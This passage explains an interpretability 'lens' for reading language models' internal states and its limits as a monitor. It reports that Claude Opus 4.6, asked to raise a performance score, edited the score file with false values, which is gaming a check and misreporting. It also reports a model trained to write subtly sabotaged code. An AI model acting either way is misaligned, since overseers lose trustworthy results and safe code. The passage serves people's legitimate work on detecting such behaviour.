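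Developers have begun to use such readings to examine models before release. Anthropic reports that during its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and the model instead edited the file that held the score. As the model wrote the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". An auditor could have caught the edit by checking the file, so the reading was more useful as evidence that the edit was not an innocent mistake.

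A reading from the lens is more valuable when the model's output looks normal. Anthropic tested the lens on a model that researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary programming requests, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the reply, even when the code looked unremarkable. It showed no such words for an unmodified model. But the researchers knew what they had trained the model to do, while someone examining an unfamiliar model would have to decide which of many words deserved attention.

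The lens is poorly suited to detecting many of the shortcuts first found in classifiers. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. The patterns it detects account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers suppressed the most active of these patterns, the model could no longer do multi-step reasoning, but it still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The lens could therefore miss a shortcut in one of those tasks, such as a preference for longer answers.
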